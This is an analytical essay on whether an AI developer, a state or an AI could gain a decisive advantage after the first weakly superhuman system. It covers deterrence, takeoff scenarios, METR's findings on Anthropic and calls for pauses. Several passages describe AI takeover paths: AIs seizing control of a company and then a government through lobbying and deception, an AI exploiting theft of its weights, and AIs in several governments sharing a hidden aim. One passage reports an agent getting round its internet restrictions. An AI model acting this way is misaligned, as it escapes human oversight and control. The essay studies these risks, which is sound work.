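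The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the plan seriously in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* but doubts it describes the real world. Deterrence works only if each side believes the other understands what superintelligence means and will risk a war to stop it. North Korea got nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would risk a war to prevent it, and a nuclear bomb is much easier to recognise than a superintelligence. Mowshowitz also expects sabotage to get harder as AI does more of the work and checks it for errors, and he wonders what a few months' delay would achieve.

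Because today's leads are short, sabotage that delays the leader by a few months could make a big difference. If the leader is four months ahead, a four-month delay lets its rival catch up. The rival would have to keep up the sabotage, though, and the leader could sabotage the rival in return.

The threat of attack is least credible against a weakly superhuman AI. A government might risk war to stop a machine that could outthink all of humanity, but would find it much harder to justify bombing a data centre over a system slightly better than the best human experts. If that system were improving itself on chips its owner already had, there might also be no giant new training run to warn rivals. By the time rivals agreed that the danger was serious enough to act on, they might be too far behind to do much about it.

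### A company, a state and an AI acting alone

Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead in technology and win a war easily, but he did not think a company could. One of Kokotajlo's readers explained part of the difference. A country 30 years ahead of the world would have better weapons, factories and soldiers, but a company with the same lead would still be one company in an ordinary country, and that country's government could seize it.

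Kokotajlo thought a company might gain control of the United States government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, with some trickery, rather than war, probably after its own AIs had gained control of the company. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* he again expects an AI takeover to be mostly non-military. A company that took this path would have to win over or deceive people who could shut it down, but it might not need a long technological lead over foreign rivals.

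A state can keep a lead more easily than a company can. It can tax the whole economy to pay for a secret project, so the project's budget grows as AI makes the country richer, and it can order its companies to share what they know. It already has an army that can use the results. But its main rivals are other states, which have spies, and several have nuclear weapons. American models are ahead of Chinese ones by an average of seven months, which would be too short for the United States to rearm before China had a similar system, unless the gap grew or the United States could stop China from getting enough chips.

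An AI acting for itself has no territory or chips, so it starts as the weakest of the three. It would need human allies, as Cortés did, or control of an organisation that had those resources. However, theft threatens it less. A company loses its lead if spies steal its best model, but a model with its own aims gains another place to run and pursue them, provided that the thieves do not retrain it in a way that changes those aims.

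## How the steps fit into ten years

To turn a weakly superhuman AI into a decisive advantage, its owner would probably use it to build better AI, then develop new technology, then produce and deploy that technology on a large scale. The owner has to stay ahead of rivals throughout, so this is not a separate stage in the timetable.

The steps can overlap. A company could start building factories while its AI was still improving. But a factory built for this year's design may be no use for next year's, so faster improvement gives the company more reason to wait.

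### Three illustrative cases

The durations in this table are illustrations, not forecasts. In each case, the owner can use a large country's industry and wants enough satellites, drones and interceptors to disarm every rival.

| | Software explosion | Steady progress | Stall near human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further self-improvement | 2 years | 4 years | None |
| Experiments and prototypes | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
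| Production and deployment | 3 years | 3 years | 8 years |
| Total | 6 years | 9 years | 10 years |
| Nearest rival | 4 months behind | 7 months behind | Level within 7 months |
| Decisive advantage by year ten | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |

In the explosion case, production and deployment take longest, because a cleverer AI can avoid many failed prototypes but still has to wait for factories. The outcome depends less on these steps than on a few months near the end of the explosion. By Chan and colleagues' figures, AI research reaches ten times its starting pace after 17 months. Suppose a rival follows the same curve four months later and neither side learns from the other. When the rival starts, the leader's software is 1.8 times as efficient as the rival's. When the leader reaches the tenfold pace, its software is 18 times as efficient, although the lead is still four months. Ord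 gives this widening gap as one reason self-improvement could produce a single winner.

The gap closes again once both sides reach the limits of what software can do. The leader would then still face four years of testing and building, and a rival with equally good AI. To win, it would have to use its few months of great superiority to hold the rival back, perhaps by sabotaging the rival's data centres or getting a government to close them. Theft could reverse the outcome. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

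The curve may also be wrong. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such growth equations only where growth was a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an explosion.

In the steady case, AI does most of the research, but ideas get harder to find just fast enough to cancel out the extra effort. Software efficiency keeps tripling each year, so the same chips can run 100 times as many AI researchers after about four years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much, according to Chan and colleagues. Self-improvement is the longest step in the table, based on the assumption that the AI also becomes strongly superhuman in those four years.

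The rival needs as long as the leader to build its weapons, so slow construction leaves the leader's seven-month lead unchanged. But it gives the rival years to notice the leader's factories and prepare decoys. The outcome could change if the rival fell several years behind, for instance because it lost its supply of chips or kept to a pause that the leader secretly broke.

In the stalled case, every major power soon has an AI about as good as the leader's. They spend most of the decade putting it to work in factories, ministries and armies. If the leader's industrial output doubled every year for eight years, it would grow 256-fold, but its rivals' output would grow too. Even a country that pulled far ahead might gain little control over a nuclear power, as the United States has found with North Korea.

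The stalled case could still end in a decisive advantage if the AIs working for several governments shared a hidden aim or obeyed one owner. This could happen without better AI or new weapons once people had handed over important jobs to those AIs, and ten years may well be enough time for that.

### Multiplying the steps

A common way to estimate the chance of a long chain of events is to multiply the probabilities of its steps. For the explosion route, the calculation is

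P(advantage) = P(E) × P(T | E) × P(D | E, T) × P(L | E, T, D)

E is a software explosion, T is developing the necessary technology in time, D is deploying enough of it, and L is staying ahead of rivals for long enough. The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier steps have succeeded.

Suppose that the chance of an explosion is 40% and the other steps have these chances, which are also only illustrations:

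| Step | With an explosion | Without one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop the technology in time | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Deploy enough of it | 65% | 40% | 50% |
| Stay ahead for long enough | 55% | 5% | 25% |
| All three | 28.6% | 0.6% | |

The explosion route contributes 40% × 28.6%, or 11.4%. The route without an explosion contributes 60% × 0.6%, or 0.4%. The total is about 12%.

Treating the steps as independent and multiplying 40% by the three averages gives 2.5%, which is almost five times too low. The averages include worlds without an intelligence explosion, where every later step is harder. After an explosion, the AI is better at designing weapons, organising factories and frustrating rivals, so the later steps tend to succeed or fail together.

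The calculation also leaves out the chance that someone gains a decisive advantage without an intelligence explosion, although in this example that adds little. An AI that took power from inside governments would skip most of the steps, so anyone who thinks that likely would have to add its probability separately.

The links between steps can also lower the total. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive military lead could provoke rivals to attack first. An explosion might also begin at several companies at almost the same time, since they use similar methods and hire from one another. If the chance of staying ahead after an explosion were 15% instead of 55%, the total would fall from 12% to about 3.5%. Doubling the chance of an explosion to 80% would instead raise the total to about 23%. People who agree about factories and submarines can therefore reach very different answers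 if they disagree about the chance of an explosion or of staying ahead after one.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Epoch AI's index of released models had shown no acceleration by September 2026. On 5 November, after working with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, METR reported that it had found an acceleration inside the company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers saw training data, computing figures and results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

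METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Since 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

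This picture differs from the one the public index gave because of unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

Caution is warranted because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as normal. METR treated those polls as very weak evidence.

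METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding. Even if it is right, it covers only the time just before the ten years begin or their first months. Staff told METR that AI mostly acts as an assistant and that people still direct the research. A doubling under those conditions makes an explosion more plausible, but does not show that progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research.

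### Forecasts of how long takeoff would last

Most published forecasts give dates for milestones, but the gaps between those dates matter more here because the ten-year period starts when the first weakly superhuman general system appears, whenever that is.

The AI Futures Project's November forecast is the most detailed recent one. Lifland and five colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher, good enough to replace a company's human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to a weakly superhuman general system, will arrive before 2028. They consider it quite possible that only months will separate the two milestones.

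On this forecast, AI would already be doing all of its developer's research when the ten years began, and the explosion could be under way. The forecasters also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson, in which superintelligence is about a year away if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion. Whether they can is the main point in dispute. The two-year explosion in the table is therefore slower than some forecasters expect, though the model's year starts from the present rather than from the first weakly superhuman system.

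They tried several ways of predicting the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line projection of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Projection of how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Projection of the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

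The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The full model gives later dates if it also has to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

The same group's forecasts have moved a great deal. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI transforms its own development by 2027. By the turn of the year, the group expected fully automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence a few years later, in 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed little. Lifland then moved his median for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 in response to METR's report.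 Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They may be right to revise a model that missed this badly, but their new dates deserve wide margins.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, though, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. In 2018, Christiano argued that weaker AI would transform the economy before more powerful AI arrived. If his new forecast is right, that transformation will have barely begun by then.

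Forecasters on the site Metaculus predict how many months will separate "weak AGI" from superintelligence. For this question, an AI is superintelligent once it can do everything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them. By the working definition, that system would be at most weakly superhuman. The forecasts therefore cover the period before the decade starts, and even a very short gap would not imply a fast takeoff afterwards.

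In late 2023, AI Impacts asked a more relevant question in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. It asked some of them about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. A narrow majority gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. The argument concerns all technology, so it covers some of the physical work that forecasts about AI software leave out. But the speedup could take up to five years, which is half the decade, and the researchers answered three years before METR's findings.

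### Pauses and calls to slow down

Developers could lengthen all these intervals by choosing to slow down, and in 2026 some briefly did. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of the month that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

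On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

METR's findings suggest that the call had not slowed Anthropic by the end of October. The company finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish described evaluators placed inside the company as part of its commitment to pacing. Evaluators can warn people about fast progress, but they don't limit it. McCandlish also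 promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own safety policy. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR believes the company has already crossed that policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Christiano wants a pause until safety and security are much better. The time a pause would add depends on when it happens. A pause before the first weakly superhuman system would delay the start of the decade and give governments longer to prepare, while a later pause would use up part of the decade, about 0.4% if it lasted two weeks.

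A pause can also add less time than it lasts. In the version of Chan and colleagues' calculation where doubling the researchers only doubles the pace of research, software takes 23 months on a fixed stock of chips to improve enough for a tenfold pace. If the developer's chips multiply 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for the world, the same improvement takes 12 months. If the developer stops research for the first six months but keeps adding chips, it takes 14 months, including the pause. The six-month pause adds only two months because research restarts with almost twice as many chips.

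A speed limit could add much more time. Ord mentions limits on how much AI may improve each month and compulsory pauses at set levels of ability. On Chan and colleagues' main figures, research reaches the tenfold pace after software efficiency has doubled about 8.5 times, which takes 17 months. Limiting software to one doubling every 4.5 months, the starting pace, would stretch this to 38 months, and limiting it to one a year would stretch it to eight and a half years, leaving almost no time for factories and weapons.

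Such a rule has to bind the leader's rivals too, or one of them might gain the decisive advantage. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing ways to verify agreements and to pause particular research inside data centres. Inspectors would need access to the data centres because satellites could not detect a software explosion on existing chips.

In the stalled case, a pause in training would not delay a decisive advantage, because the AI that governments and companies were already using would be good enough for the jobs they were giving it. Slowing that route would require limits on the jobs themselves.
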